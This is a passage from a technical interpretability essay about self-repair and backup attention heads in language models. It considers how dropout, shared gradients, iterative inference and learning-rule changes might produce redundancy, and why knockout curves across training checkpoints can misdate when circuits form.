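Robustness to skipped layers does not require backups either. A model could become robust by doing less in each layer, so that skipping any one layer hurts performance only slightly. A knockout would then have a small effect because the layer's direct effect was small, and the self-repair formula would give a value near zero.

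### A test with matched models

A researcher could test whether dropout contributes to self-repair by training models that differ only in dropout rate and comparing how they respond to knockouts. No such experiment appears to have been published, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Without one, we can't say how much of the compensation in GPT-2 small is due to dropout.

The models should have the same architecture and initial weights, and train on the same data in the same order. Each dropout rate would need several runs with different random seeds, because two models trained at the same rate might develop different backups. It would also help to apply dropout to attention weights in some runs and to layer outputs in others. If models develop backups because dropout imitates a head knockout, dropping attention weights should have the larger effect.

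Keeping the other training settings the same could put some models at a disadvantage, since the best learning rate may depend on dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for different rates of layer dropout. The best values stayed about the same at most rates, as long as the outputs of the surviving layers were scaled up by 1/(1 − p) during training. A researcher would have to check whether this also holds for ordinary dropout.

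Choosing which checkpoints to compare is harder. If dropout slows learning, as the results of Liu and colleagues suggest, the model trained with dropout will be worse at predicting text after the same number of steps, and this might explain a difference in self-repair. Comparing the models at equal loss, measured with dropout turned off, avoids this problem, but the model with dropout will have trained for longer, which could also explain a difference. If the difference has the same sign at equal loss and at equal steps, neither model quality nor training time is likely to explain it.

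The researcher should also compare knockouts that remove the same direct contribution, as Gupta and colleagues did across model sizes, because one model's name movers might contribute 3 logits and another's only 1. Resample ablation would be better than zero ablation here. Dropout zeroes activations during training, so a model trained with it might lose less performance under zero ablation even if no component replaces the missing information.

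Measuring only the total self-repair in each model could hide dropout's effect on the backups. Suppose that a knockout removes 1 logit in each of two models. In the model trained with dropout, standby heads restore 0.4 logits and reduced erasure restores 0.1. In the model trained without it, standby heads restore 0.1 and reduced erasure restores 0.4. Both models restore 0.5 logits, but dropout has quadrupled the standby heads' contribution. The researcher would have to separate the sources of repair, hold the final normalisation fixed, and use joint knockouts to find backups that do little in the intact model.

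If standby heads restored more at higher dropout rates, across seeds and under both ways of matching the models, dropout would be a contributing cause. If they restored about as much at every rate, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture, at least for models of that size and design. Backups that appeared only in the runs with dropout would support the original conjecture most directly, even though other models compensate without dropout.

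Training such models is no longer a large project. In a post on a personal blog, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, Thomas (2026) describes training a model the size of GPT-2 small without dropout and comparing its test loss with a baseline's. One run with dropout and one without would be too few to settle the question, but enough to develop the measurements.

Liu and colleagues have released their models, so a first comparison might not require any training. The Pythia versions are better candidates than the BERT ones, since BERT doesn't predict text from left to right and would need a different version of the task. A researcher would first have to check that the models reliably choose the right name in IOI sentences at every dropout rate. If a model doesn't, it may not have any name movers to knock out.

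## Testing other explanations of redundancy from training

Models trained without dropout also compensate for knockouts, so something else in training must be able to produce redundancy. The simplest candidate is gradient descent, which changes every weight at each step in the direction that reduces the loss. If two components can both help with an answer, it trains both on the same error.

### Components that share an error signal

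Take a model with two parts, a and b, whose output should be 1:

y = a + b

loss = (y − 1)² / 2

The gradient is y − 1 for both a and b, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step. Their difference therefore stays constant until they add up to 1.

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Output after removing a | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |

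In the second row, a could have solved the task alone by growing to 1, but b learned too because it received the same gradient. The model now depends less on a, although training did not reward this.

Here a and b share the work, and b is not a backup. It contributes 0.2 whether or not a is present, so removing a lowers the output by exactly the 0.8 that a contributed. To be a backup, b would have to write more when a is missing, so it would have to read something that a affects.

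In a real network, a component's contribution depends on several weights multiplied together, which favours components that start with larger contributions. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) analysed a model in which each contribution is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight that start out equal. Larger contributions grow faster, and the ratio between them stays fixed. For example, two contributions that start at 0.04 and 0.01 end at 0.8 and 0.2. Depending on the starting ratio, a shared error signal can therefore produce anything from an even split to one component contributing nearly everything.

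Whether training then favours silencing the surplus components seems to depend on the task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a single attention layer in which heads specialise in stages. Redundant heads in that layer add lasting noise to the output unless the normalisation of the attention weights suppresses them. In other work on regression from examples in the prompt, surplus components eventually become harmless. The single-layer model can explain why redundant heads exist, but it can't explain self-repair because it has no residual stream or later layers.

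### What a dormant backup could have learned from

A backup that does nothing while the main component works has a different problem. Suppose that q is 1 when the main component is active and 0 when it is missing, and that

y = q × a + (1 − q) × b

With the same loss as before, the gradient is (y − 1) × q for a and (y − 1) × (1 − q) for b. If q = 1 and a = 0.8, the output is still 0.2 too low. The gradient for a is −0.2, so training keeps increasing a. The gradient for b is zero, so examples like this don't change b, however many the model sees.

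A fully dormant backup must therefore have learned its function on other inputs, earlier in training, or while the main component was disabled. If it learned earlier and has been dormant on all inputs since, it must also still work despite weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, weights that receive no gradient halve about every 7,000 steps. A backup that still works after a long training run is therefore probably active on some inputs.

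A component that is nearly unused can still be useful in later training. Sager and colleagues trained small networks on addition and then retrained them on subtraction. Many neurons in the addition networks had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. Retraining took 652 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 90% accuracy, but 1,204 epochs if the researchers first set these neurons' weights to zero. The zeroed neurons stayed at zero because they receive no gradient when their incoming weights and bias are all zero. This shows that the weak neurons were spare capacity for further training, but not that they would compensate for a knockout.

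Backups are seldom fully dormant. The eight backup name movers already contributed to the answer in the intact model, so IOI sentences could have trained them directly. To find out which text a suspected backup is learning from, a researcher could compute the gradients of its weights at several checkpoints, separately for IOI sentences and other text.

### Natural dropout

A deployed model never undergoes a knockout, so McGrath and colleagues asked whether the Hydra effect might be useful during training. They suggested that gradient descent might occasionally break a component, in which case it would help if the rest of the network could compensate. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was a conjecture. They also mentioned another suggested explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

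Natural dropout would give a dormant backup a training signal, since the error returns when the main component breaks. In the additive model, though, this isn't enough to produce a standby. Suppose training has reached a = 1 and b = 0, and then a breaks and falls to 0. Both parts now receive the same gradient and end at 0.5 each, so they share the work. To become a standby, b would also have to learn to stay inactive whenever a is working.

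The breakages would also have to be fairly common or long-lasting. In the invented dropout example, the backup reduced the loss from 0.693 to 0.201 whenever the main head was missing. An intact backup would therefore reduce the average loss by about 0.05 if the main head were missing on one training step in ten, but by only about 0.0005 if it were missing on one step in a thousand. However, a component might stay broken for many steps in a row, which would give the backup a period of concentrated learning that ordinary dropout doesn't provide.

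If natural dropout is responsible, checkpoints should show the main component's contribution collapsing before the backup grows. Less stable training runs should produce more backup heads, and those heads should be able to replace the particular components that broke. McGrath and colleagues studied a finished model, so they couldn't test these predictions. Researchers could test the explanation directly by disabling a main head for short periods during training, then comparing the result with a run in which they disabled an unrelated head for the same periods.

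A temporary loss of ability isn't enough to show that something broke. During training, the Pythia models go through a stage of favouring the wrong name in IOI sentences. *Copying Before Suppression* takes the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model and traces it back through training. When the model was most often wrong, this head gave the name's second mention only 0.0088 of its attention. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the figure was 0.849. The two larger models tested showed the same contrast. The head seems not to have taken on its role yet when the errors peaked, rather than to have broken.

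### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discussed the iterative inference hypothesis, which could explain redundancy without any damage during training. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and many components each reduce its error. Suppose an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, and several later heads are able to copy it. The first of these heads copies the name and probably also signals that the copying is done. If a researcher knocks out that head, the original signal remains in the residual stream, and a later head can copy the name instead.

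The toy model can be changed to work this way by letting b supply a fraction k of whatever a leaves missing:

y = a + k × (1 − a)

If a = 0.8 and k = 0.5, then b contributes 0.1 and the output is 0.9. Removing a raises b's contribution to 0.5, so the output falls by 0.4 instead of 0.8. Thus b, which was already useful in the intact model, repairs half of the loss.

Ordinary training can strengthen this response. The output of 0.9 is still too low, so if a's contribution stays the same, gradient descent increases k. At k = 1, the intact output is correct and removing a no longer changes it, even though a was never missing during training.

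This depends on b reading a. If a were always 0.8, b could learn to write 0.2 every time, and there would be no self-repair. But if a contributes 0.6 on some inputs and 0.9 on others, a constant can't correct both. Variation in how well the main component works could therefore be enough for a later component to learn to compensate. The toy model makes this easy by fixing the right answer at 1, whereas a language model has to infer from the context what is missing.

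There is some evidence that real heads respond to whether their task has already been done. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less. For example, the direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell when they added three times its normal output. For such self-repressing heads, the decrease was proportional to the amount added.

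Other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mix of both responses, so self-repression is not a general rule. Also, the experiment tests how a head responds to its own output, while self-repair requires a later head to respond to an earlier one. A more relevant experiment is the earlier one in which the backup name movers began copying names after reading the name movers' residual stream.

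Rushing and Nanda also listed evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis. Their impression was that self-repair doesn't occur for induction heads, which has since been disputed, or for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Perhaps these jobs are so basic that the model always relies on particular heads for them. The hypothesis also doesn't fit circuits with several specialised steps, such as the one S-inhibition heads perform, because a model can't easily repeat these steps in layer after layer. Iterative inference may therefore explain self-repair in only some tasks.

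Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between neighbouring layers, which show that later layers respond to earlier ones in undamaged models. In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. A line break averaged 12.4, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". This supports the general idea of repeated revision, but the next layer mostly removes something, whereas a backup has to supply what is missing.

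The two effects also differ in the distance between the layers involved. Patrawala and colleagues found that non-adjacent layers did not oppose each other on average, so the correction comes almost entirely from the next layer. In an example from Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues knocked out attention layer 18 and found the compensating increase in attention layer 20. Patrawala and colleagues did not study Chinchilla, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the two effects probably have different mechanisms.

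### Heads that learned on other inputs

Iterative inference may explain why a backup head has little effect until another head is knocked out, but it doesn't explain how several heads came to have the same ability. They may have learned it on different kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers moving names on ordinary text too. These heads might, for instance, copy names in long passages of dialogue and be redundant only in the short sentences of the IOI task.

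This would solve the dormancy problem, because other text would keep training the head even if it received no gradient from IOI sentences. It would also help explain why the eight backup name movers behaved so differently in the intact model. If they had formed during training as replacements for the name movers, we might expect them to resemble the name movers more closely.

If reuse explains a backup, knocking it out should do noticeable damage on the text where it normally works, even if it does almost none on IOI sentences. A model trained without that kind of text should also have a weaker backup or none. The second test is more informative because activity on ordinary text in the finished model doesn't prove that the head learned its behaviour from that text. It might have learned to copy names in IOI-like sentences and then generalised.

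Several components may also learn to give the same answer because the input contains several clues to it. This is the explanation in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. Its theory starts from data in which a hidden variable, such as the topic of a document, influences several separate passages. Write z for the topic and x₁ to xₘ for the passages. If the passages are independent once the topic is known, then

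log p(z | x₁, …, xₘ) = log p(z) + e₁ + … + eₘ − log p(x₁, …, xₘ)

Each e measures how strongly one passage supports the topic. Because these values add together, different components can specialise in different passages. The theory assumes that learning to use one passage hardly interferes with learning to use another. If a researcher removes one component, the others can still identify the topic from the remaining passages.

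A head-level Hydra effect appeared only in the models whose training data had this kind of structure. In larger experiments, models trained on text from an artificial grammar also showed the effect, as did OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language. Models trained on sequences in which each token depended only on a few preceding ones did not show it.

The theory explains the size of the effect less well. Under its assumptions, removing one of the specialised components leaves the average support for the right token at least as high as before, but self-repair in ordinary models is usually partial. The theory also doesn't fit the backup name movers well, because the name "Mary" appears only once in the example IOI sentence, so the main heads and their backups have to copy it from the same place. A researcher could test the explanation in other tasks by removing one clue from the input and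 checking whether only some of the redundant components stop contributing.

These explanations are compatible, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. A head might learn to copy names on other text, stay inactive in IOI sentences because an earlier head has already responded, and become a more reliable replacement if that earlier head occasionally fails during training.

### Changing the learning rule after a circuit has formed

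These explanations concern how redundancy arises, but the amount of redundancy in a finished model may reflect only the later part of training. Sager and colleagues showed this with small networks trained to add two numbers modulo 31, where 20 + 15 gives 4 because the count starts again after 30. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later became able to solve new ones, which is known as grokking. The researchers varied the learning rule, which turns errors into weight changes during training. All the networks that grokked used the same algorithm, which represents numbers as angles on a circle, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons.

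To measure this spread, the researchers took the size sⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights in a layer of n neurons and computed the participation:

participation = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (n × (s₁² + … + sₙ²))

If four neurons have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1, the participation is 16 / (4 × 4) = 1. If the sizes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the participation is 1 / (4 × 1) = 0.25. Multiplying by n gives the effective number of neurons, 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

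Standard training gave a participation of about 0.60, equivalent to 154 of the layer's 256 neurons. The researchers then rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same size without changing its direction, which raised the participation to 0.99, or 254 neurons. In the model with products of weights, the same change prevents larger contributions from growing proportionally faster, so contributions that start at 0.04 and 0.01 end at about 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

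In another experiment, the researchers trained networks for 20,000 epochs with one rule, then for 30,000 more with the other. Control networks used the same rule throughout.

| First rule | Second rule | Participation at the switch | Participation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equal gradients | 0.613 | 0.991 |
| Equal gradients | Standard | 0.990 | 0.722 (still falling) |
| Standard | Standard | 0.613 | 0.610 |
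| Equal gradients | Equal gradients | 0.990 | 0.990 |

All four conditions used the same task and training data, and test accuracy was at least 97.5% in each. Changing the learning rule reorganised a circuit that already worked.

The difference in spread came from the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. If a neuron's gradient is too small, the decay shrinks its weights until the neuron hardly contributes. When Sager and colleagues adjusted only the decay, participation was 0.993, the same as when they equalised the gradients. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, participation stayed at 0.574. The difference therefore didn't come from the task or from any pressure to survive the loss of a neuron.

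Outgoing weights are an imperfect measure of what a neuron does, because larger incoming weights can make up for smaller outgoing ones. So the researchers also removed neurons one at a time and measured how evenly the effects on the right answer were distributed across neurons. By this measure, participation was 0.72 in networks switched to equal gradients, compared with 0.40 in networks that continued with standard training. The computation had spread out, though less than the outgoing weights suggested.

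Participation doesn't measure whether a network has backups. In the additive model, two parts that contribute 0.5 each have a participation of 1 and no self-repair. A main part that contributes 1 and a dormant backup that contributes 0 have a participation of 0.5, even if the backup can fully replace the main part. The switching experiment therefore doesn't show that a learning rule can create or remove standby components.

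It does show that we can't always tell how a circuit formed from its final spread. A network with a participation of 0.99 may have been trained with equal gradients from the start, or it may have used a much more concentrated circuit for its first 20,000 epochs. The spread can also change without a switch. In standard training, participation was at least 0.997 when the networks had just memorised their training examples, but fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time they could solve new ones.

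The effect may be smaller in large language models. Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on simple stories. When weight decay acted through the gradients, as in their main experiments, 24% of the MLP neurons ended up nearly unused. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser that applies the decay separately, only 0.9% did. They didn't switch learning rules partway through training the language model or measure participation among its attention heads, so it is unknown how much a change of rule would reorganise a circuit like the one for IOI.

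## Dating a circuit from knockouts at successive checkpoints

A circuit can reorganise while the model's performance stays the same, so researchers use knockouts at successive checkpoints to find out when it formed. They usually choose a component that matters in the finished model, knock it out at each checkpoint, and date it to the first checkpoint where the knockout lowers the logit difference by more than a threshold. The threshold may be a fixed amount, such as 1 logit, or a fraction of the largest drop across checkpoints, such as half.

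For a component that writes straight to the output, the height of the curve depends on two quantities:

knockout effect = direct effect × (1 − share compensated)

A rise in the curve can therefore mean that the component contributes more or that the rest of the network compensates less.

### How compensation distorts the curve

The table shows an invented component, A, at four checkpoints in two cases. A's direct effect is the same in both cases, but compensation develops late in one and early in the other. All effects are in logits.

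| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Late compensation: share restored | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Late compensation: knockout effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Early compensation: share restored | 0% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Early compensation: knockout effect | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With late compensation, the half-maximum rule gives the right date. The knockout curve peaks at 1 and passes 0.5 at checkpoint 2, when the direct effect also reaches half its maximum. A contributes as much at checkpoint 4 as at checkpoint 3, but the curve falls after its peak, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model used A as a temporary scaffold.

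Early compensation makes the date wrong. The curve doesn't pass half its maximum of 1.2 until checkpoint 4. If the checkpoints were at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps, the researcher would date A to step 8,000 instead of step 2,000. The curve rose at step 8,000 because the compensation weakened, not because A changed.

A joint knockout can correct both errors. Suppose that all the compensation comes from one backup, B, which adds nothing in the intact model. Removing A and B together takes away A's contribution and prevents B from replacing it, so the joint effect is 0, 1, 2 and 2 in both cases. Subtracting the effect of removing A alone gives the amount B could restore:

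| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint knockout of A and B, either case | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Restored by B, late compensation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Restored by B, early compensation | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The bottom row shows that B lost more than half of its capacity at checkpoint 4, which explains the misleading rise in A's curve.

If B also contributes in the intact model, the joint knockout indicates when the pair formed rather than when A did. Suppose B adds 0.5 logits at the last two checkpoints. The joint effect is then 0, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and it first passes half of its maximum at checkpoint 3.

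Suppose instead that at checkpoint 4 a later component erases 1.8 of the 2 logits that A writes. Knocking out A then lowers the logit difference by 0.2, as does knocking out both components. A's net influence really has shrunk, although its direct effect is still 2 logits.

These patterns are invented, but compensation probably does change during pretraining, as the correction between neighbouring layers did in OLMo 7B.

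### The IOI circuit in Pythia

Even without compensation, dating a circuit by its final components can fail because the model may have used other components earlier. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes this in Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. At each of a model's 154 checkpoints, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting each connection, and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the circuit's attention heads for particular behaviours, such as moving names.

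In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 (head 6 of layer 4) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads continue sequences such as days of the week. The main one, head 5.9, also lost its behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. A researcher who followed only the final model's name movers could therefore date the circuit to long after the model had learned the task.

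To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the researchers measured how much each step of the circuit depended on the expected kind of head. For example, they measured the effect of knocking out the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, then divided it by the effect of knocking out every component that could influence them. If the two effects were 3 and 4 logits, the score would be 75%.

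They computed these scores in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. None of the scores changed dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Because the scores group heads by what they do, a circuit can keep the same score, and so the same formation date, after all its original heads have been replaced.

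These scores are also less vulnerable to backup heads than an ordinary knockout, because the researchers used path patching, which limits how other heads can respond. The earlier gradient-based search has no such protection, so it may have left a dormant backup out of the circuit, and that head would then have no score.

The study suggests that self-repair may help keep performance stable while heads change, but didn't test this. Self-repair alone can't transfer a role from one head to another, because it doesn't change the weights. It could limit the drop in performance while training strengthens a replacement. To test this, a researcher could knock out head 4.6 shortly before it stops moving names. If the heads that later replace it respond immediately, they were already able to act as backups.

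Another result from the same study is a reason not to reuse groups of heads from GPT-2 small in joint knockouts on other models. In the Pythia models, copy suppression heads help with the IOI task by lowering the score of the wrong name, the one the sentence repeats, whereas their counterparts in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. So a group that researchers should treat as negative heads in one model may belong to the main circuit in another.

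### Turnover among induction heads

The highest-ranked heads in a circuit can also change while it is forming. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn to retrieve a value from earlier in the text. They tested three steps separately: binding a token to the one before it, finding the earlier match, and carrying the value forward. Binding became usable first. The top-ranked heads changed during formation, but the relation between the steps stayed the same.

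Changing the early training data made the matching step develop sooner, although binding was usable with or without the change. The steps of a circuit can therefore form at different times, and the training data may affect the timing of some steps more than others.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured how much a circuit's membership changes in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu ran each model, at up to ten checkpoints, on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears early and A appears again later. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the later A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position.

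Xu then compared the heads that passed this test at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training. Xu measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of four heads with two in common would score 2/6, or 0.33. The scores were 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, and they stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu used thresholds from 30 to 100.

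Each final circuit has only three or four heads, so one head changes the score a lot. Different histories can also produce the same score. In OLMo, new heads joined the circuit and none left. In OLMoE, the two heads with the strongest induction pattern at the first checkpoint lost it almost completely, falling from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1.

Xu zeroed groups of these heads to test whether they still mattered. The table gives the percentage-point change in the model's accuracy at predicting B.

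| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that later lost the induction pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that later lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that gained the pattern later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

At the end of training, knocking out the OLMoE heads that had lost the pattern lowered accuracy on this test by 4 points, less than half the earlier drop. The intact models' accuracy was only about 4 to 5% at that point, so the knockout removed nearly all of it. The drop was smaller because there was little accuracy to lose, and the heads may have been just as necessary as before.

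The table also suggests that the two OLMoE groups weren't backups for each other. If they had been, removing one group would have done little damage. Instead, the effects of removing each group separately add up to 8.3 points, more than the model's total accuracy, as we would expect if both groups were needed.

Xu's explanation is that heads that lose the induction pattern can take on different roles. All three Pythia heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads began attending from a token to its earlier occurrence, a step that induction depends on. One of them, head 6.1, no longer showed any induction pattern at the end, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing head 3.15, which had never been an induction head by this test, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random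 heads in the same layer. Attention patterns alone therefore can't establish when a head joined or left a circuit.

Xu concludes that the Pythia heads left the circuit, and their attention patterns make this plausible. The null result from the group knockout doesn't rule out a backup role, though, because the final induction heads were still working. Removing both groups would be the obvious test, but accuracy would be a poor measure because removing the final heads alone already eliminates most of the model's 4 to 5% accuracy, leaving almost no room for a further drop. The logit difference could still show a change.

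The network around a head can also change a lot after the head forms. Two of OLMo 1B's three final induction heads had passed Xu's test by 10 billion tokens. Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, the share of the model's heads that were attention sinks rose from 7.4% to 70.3%. Xu didn't measure compensation, but a knockout curve that spans this period measures the same head's effect in two very different networks.

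### When the model is still near chance

At early checkpoints, a knockout may have no effect simply because the model can't do the task yet. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran into this problem with OLMo-2-1B, which they followed through ten checkpoints of a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. For several tasks, they found a circuit at each checkpoint, zeroed it, and compared the damage with that from a random set of components of the same size and type:

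necessity = (accuracy after random knockout − accuracy after circuit knockout) / intact accuracy

For most of training, the model stayed near chance on addition, multiple-choice science questions and a colour-copying task. We can't tell from a low necessity score in this period whether parts of the circuit had already formed.

The last two checkpoints came after an extra phase of training on curated data with a falling learning rate. In this phase, accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on the colour task. If the components also became more necessary during this phase, that would not show that the circuits had just formed, because the components could have existed long before and only then become accurate enough, or their outputs strong enough, to change the model's answers.

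The IOI task gives the clearest results because its circuit's necessity was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase. After the extra phase, it was only 9 to 13%. This drop follows the same pattern as the invented case of late compensation, and new backups are one possible explanation.

A change in the random control could produce the same drop. Suppose intact accuracy is 90%, a random knockout leaves 80%, and removing the circuit leaves 30%. Necessity is then (80 − 30)/90, or 56%. If the random knockout later leaves only 40%, necessity falls to (40 − 30)/90, or 11%, even though removing the circuit still leaves 30%. This is a realistic concern in a model with only 272 components, where random knockouts as large as the circuit reduced accuracy on the colour task from at least 93% to between 38% and 63%.

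The circuits may also have become less complete. Li and Subramani kept only components that ranked highly on at least 95% of prompts. In a smaller version of the IOI circuit, these shared components made up 19 to 26% of the circuit for an average prompt through most of the main phase, but only 7% after the extra phase. If different prompts had come to rely on different components, removing the few they still shared would do less damage. Li and Subramani don't separate these explanations, so the drop in necessity is not yet evidence of self-repair.

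The same study also found that, in five other models, knocking out a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers damaged that task about as much as knocking out another task's circuit. With one search method, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. At any stage of training, a rising knockout curve may therefore show when the model came to depend on general-purpose components, some of which could have formed long before the task-specific ones.

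Total effects also give too late a date for any component whose output isn't used until another component forms. Suppose one head finds a name from checkpoint 2 onwards, but the head that copies the name forms at checkpoint 3. Removing the first head has no effect before checkpoint 3, because nothing uses its output. Both heads are then dated to checkpoint 3, when they start to work as a pair.

### Defining a circuit by individual necessity

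Redundancy causes further trouble if the definition of a circuit depends on single knockouts. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) defines the parts of a circuit as the components that are individually necessary, meaning that removing any one of them destroys the capability. Dong counts these parts shortly after the capability appears and calls the number K.

K matters because Dong's theory uses it to predict formation dates. The theory assumes that the final step in forming a circuit requires all the missing parts to line up at once, with no reward for getting only some of them right. For a circuit and the part that appears first,

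arrival time of circuit / arrival time of first part = e^(β(K − 1))

where β is a constant that researchers have to measure. In the Pythia models it is about 0.23. An induction circuit has two parts under this definition, a head that attends to the previous token and the induction head itself. The ratio is then e^0.23, or 1.26. If the previous-token head appears at step 1,000, induction should appear at about step 1,260.

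Suppose a model has two interchangeable heads for every part. No single head is necessary, so K is 0 and the ratio is 0.79. The formula would then date the circuit to before its first part formed. Even one redundant part is enough to change the prediction, because a K of 1 gives a ratio of 1, which removes the delay.

Dong found that this happens in practice. He measured how well Pythia models of four sizes copied text with one head removed at a time, at two checkpoints each. Shortly after copying appeared, exactly two heads were necessary in the smallest model, the expected previous-token and induction heads. At the final checkpoint of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, no single head was necessary, and accuracy was 0.95 with or without any one of them.

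A researcher who repeated single knockouts until the end of training in such a model could conclude that the circuit had disappeared, even though the model still copied almost perfectly. Dong attributes the result to the capability spreading into interchangeable copies. The reported comparison is between small models early in training and large models late in training, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to training time and how much to size.

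Accuracy can also stay high after a damaging knockout even if nothing compensates. Suppose three heads each add 1 logit to the right token's margin, for a total of 3 logits. Removing one head reduces the margin to 2, and the model still gives the right answer. Dong recognised this problem in a larger set of tests and used the margin wherever accuracy was at 100%. The 0.95 result is an accuracy, so it doesn't show how far the margin fell or whether other heads contributed more.

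Dong's solution is to count parts only shortly after a capability appears, before copies have developed. This would work in the invented case of late compensation, but not in the case of early compensation, where a backup restores 90% of A's contribution as soon as A forms. Checking more checkpoints might not reveal the mistake, because a circuit that was redundant from the start can have a low count throughout. Redundancy can be a problem even before a capability appears. Dong reports that a causal test of one early signal was inconclusive because the precursor, the component that forms first, was redundant.

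The larger set of tests covered seven capabilities in models of three sizes, at five fairly early checkpoints. In the 32 cases with at least two necessary parts, removing one part left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left all of it. Dong takes this as evidence that circuits need all their parts at once. However, a head counted as a necessary part only if removing it destroyed the capability, and this criterion partly guaranteed a large drop. A circuit with a backup for every head would have had no necessary parts, so it wouldn't have been among the 32 cases.

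Dong also tried a definition that allows for redundancy: the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroys the capability. This group grew from one or two heads in small models early in training to three in large models late in training. As Dong acknowledges, its size can't replace K in the formula, because it counts the heads that must be removed to destroy the capability rather than the heads that had to form to produce it. Suppose a circuit needs one finder and one copier, and the model has three interchangeable heads of each kind. Removing all three finders or all three copiers destroys the capability, so the smallest such group has three heads, although a working circuit needs only two.

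### Are induction heads exposed?

Researchers have dated induction heads more often than any other circuit, so it matters whether self-repair affects them. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that it doesn't, but this was anecdotal. If they are right, knockout curves for induction heads should be easier to interpret than those for name movers.

Even so, results described earlier suggest that knocking out a single induction head is an unreliable way to date a circuit. No single head was necessary for copying in Dong's larger models, removing five induction heads from GPT-2 large did little damage, and removing one head from GPT-Neo made three similar ones useful.

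In each case, several heads may have been copying in parallel all along. Rushing and Nanda could therefore be right about self-repair even if single knockouts give the wrong date for the circuit. Testing this would require measuring how the other heads' direct effects change when an induction head is knocked out.

Direct effects are less reliable far from the output, and the final induction heads that Xu identified in Pythia 1B are in layers 4 and 7 of 16. This may be part of why induction heads seemed unaffected.

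Knocking out a well-chosen group seems to work better. In Pythia 1B, knocking out the final induction heads eliminated most of the model's remaining accuracy on Xu's test, and other heads made up for little of the loss. This roughly agrees with Dong's finding that removing three heads could destroy copying in the larger models, although the two studies used different tests.

Most published dates for induction heads come from attention patterns, which later components can't alter by compensating for a knockout. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that these heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models, in line with an earlier estimate of 2 to 5 billion. Xu dates them to 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, but the previous checkpoint in that study was at 1.1 billion. The pattern could have appeared at any point between the two, so the dates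 don't conflict.

Dong's results suggest that such dates are also fairly regular. In five Pythia models, the induction pattern took about 1.24 times as long to appear as the previous-token pattern. Dong fixed this ratio in advance and used it to predict when the induction pattern would appear in six other models, without counting parts with knockouts. The median error was 5%. Five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so they were a fairly easy test. The sixth, OLMo-1B, is from a different family and had nearly the same ratio.

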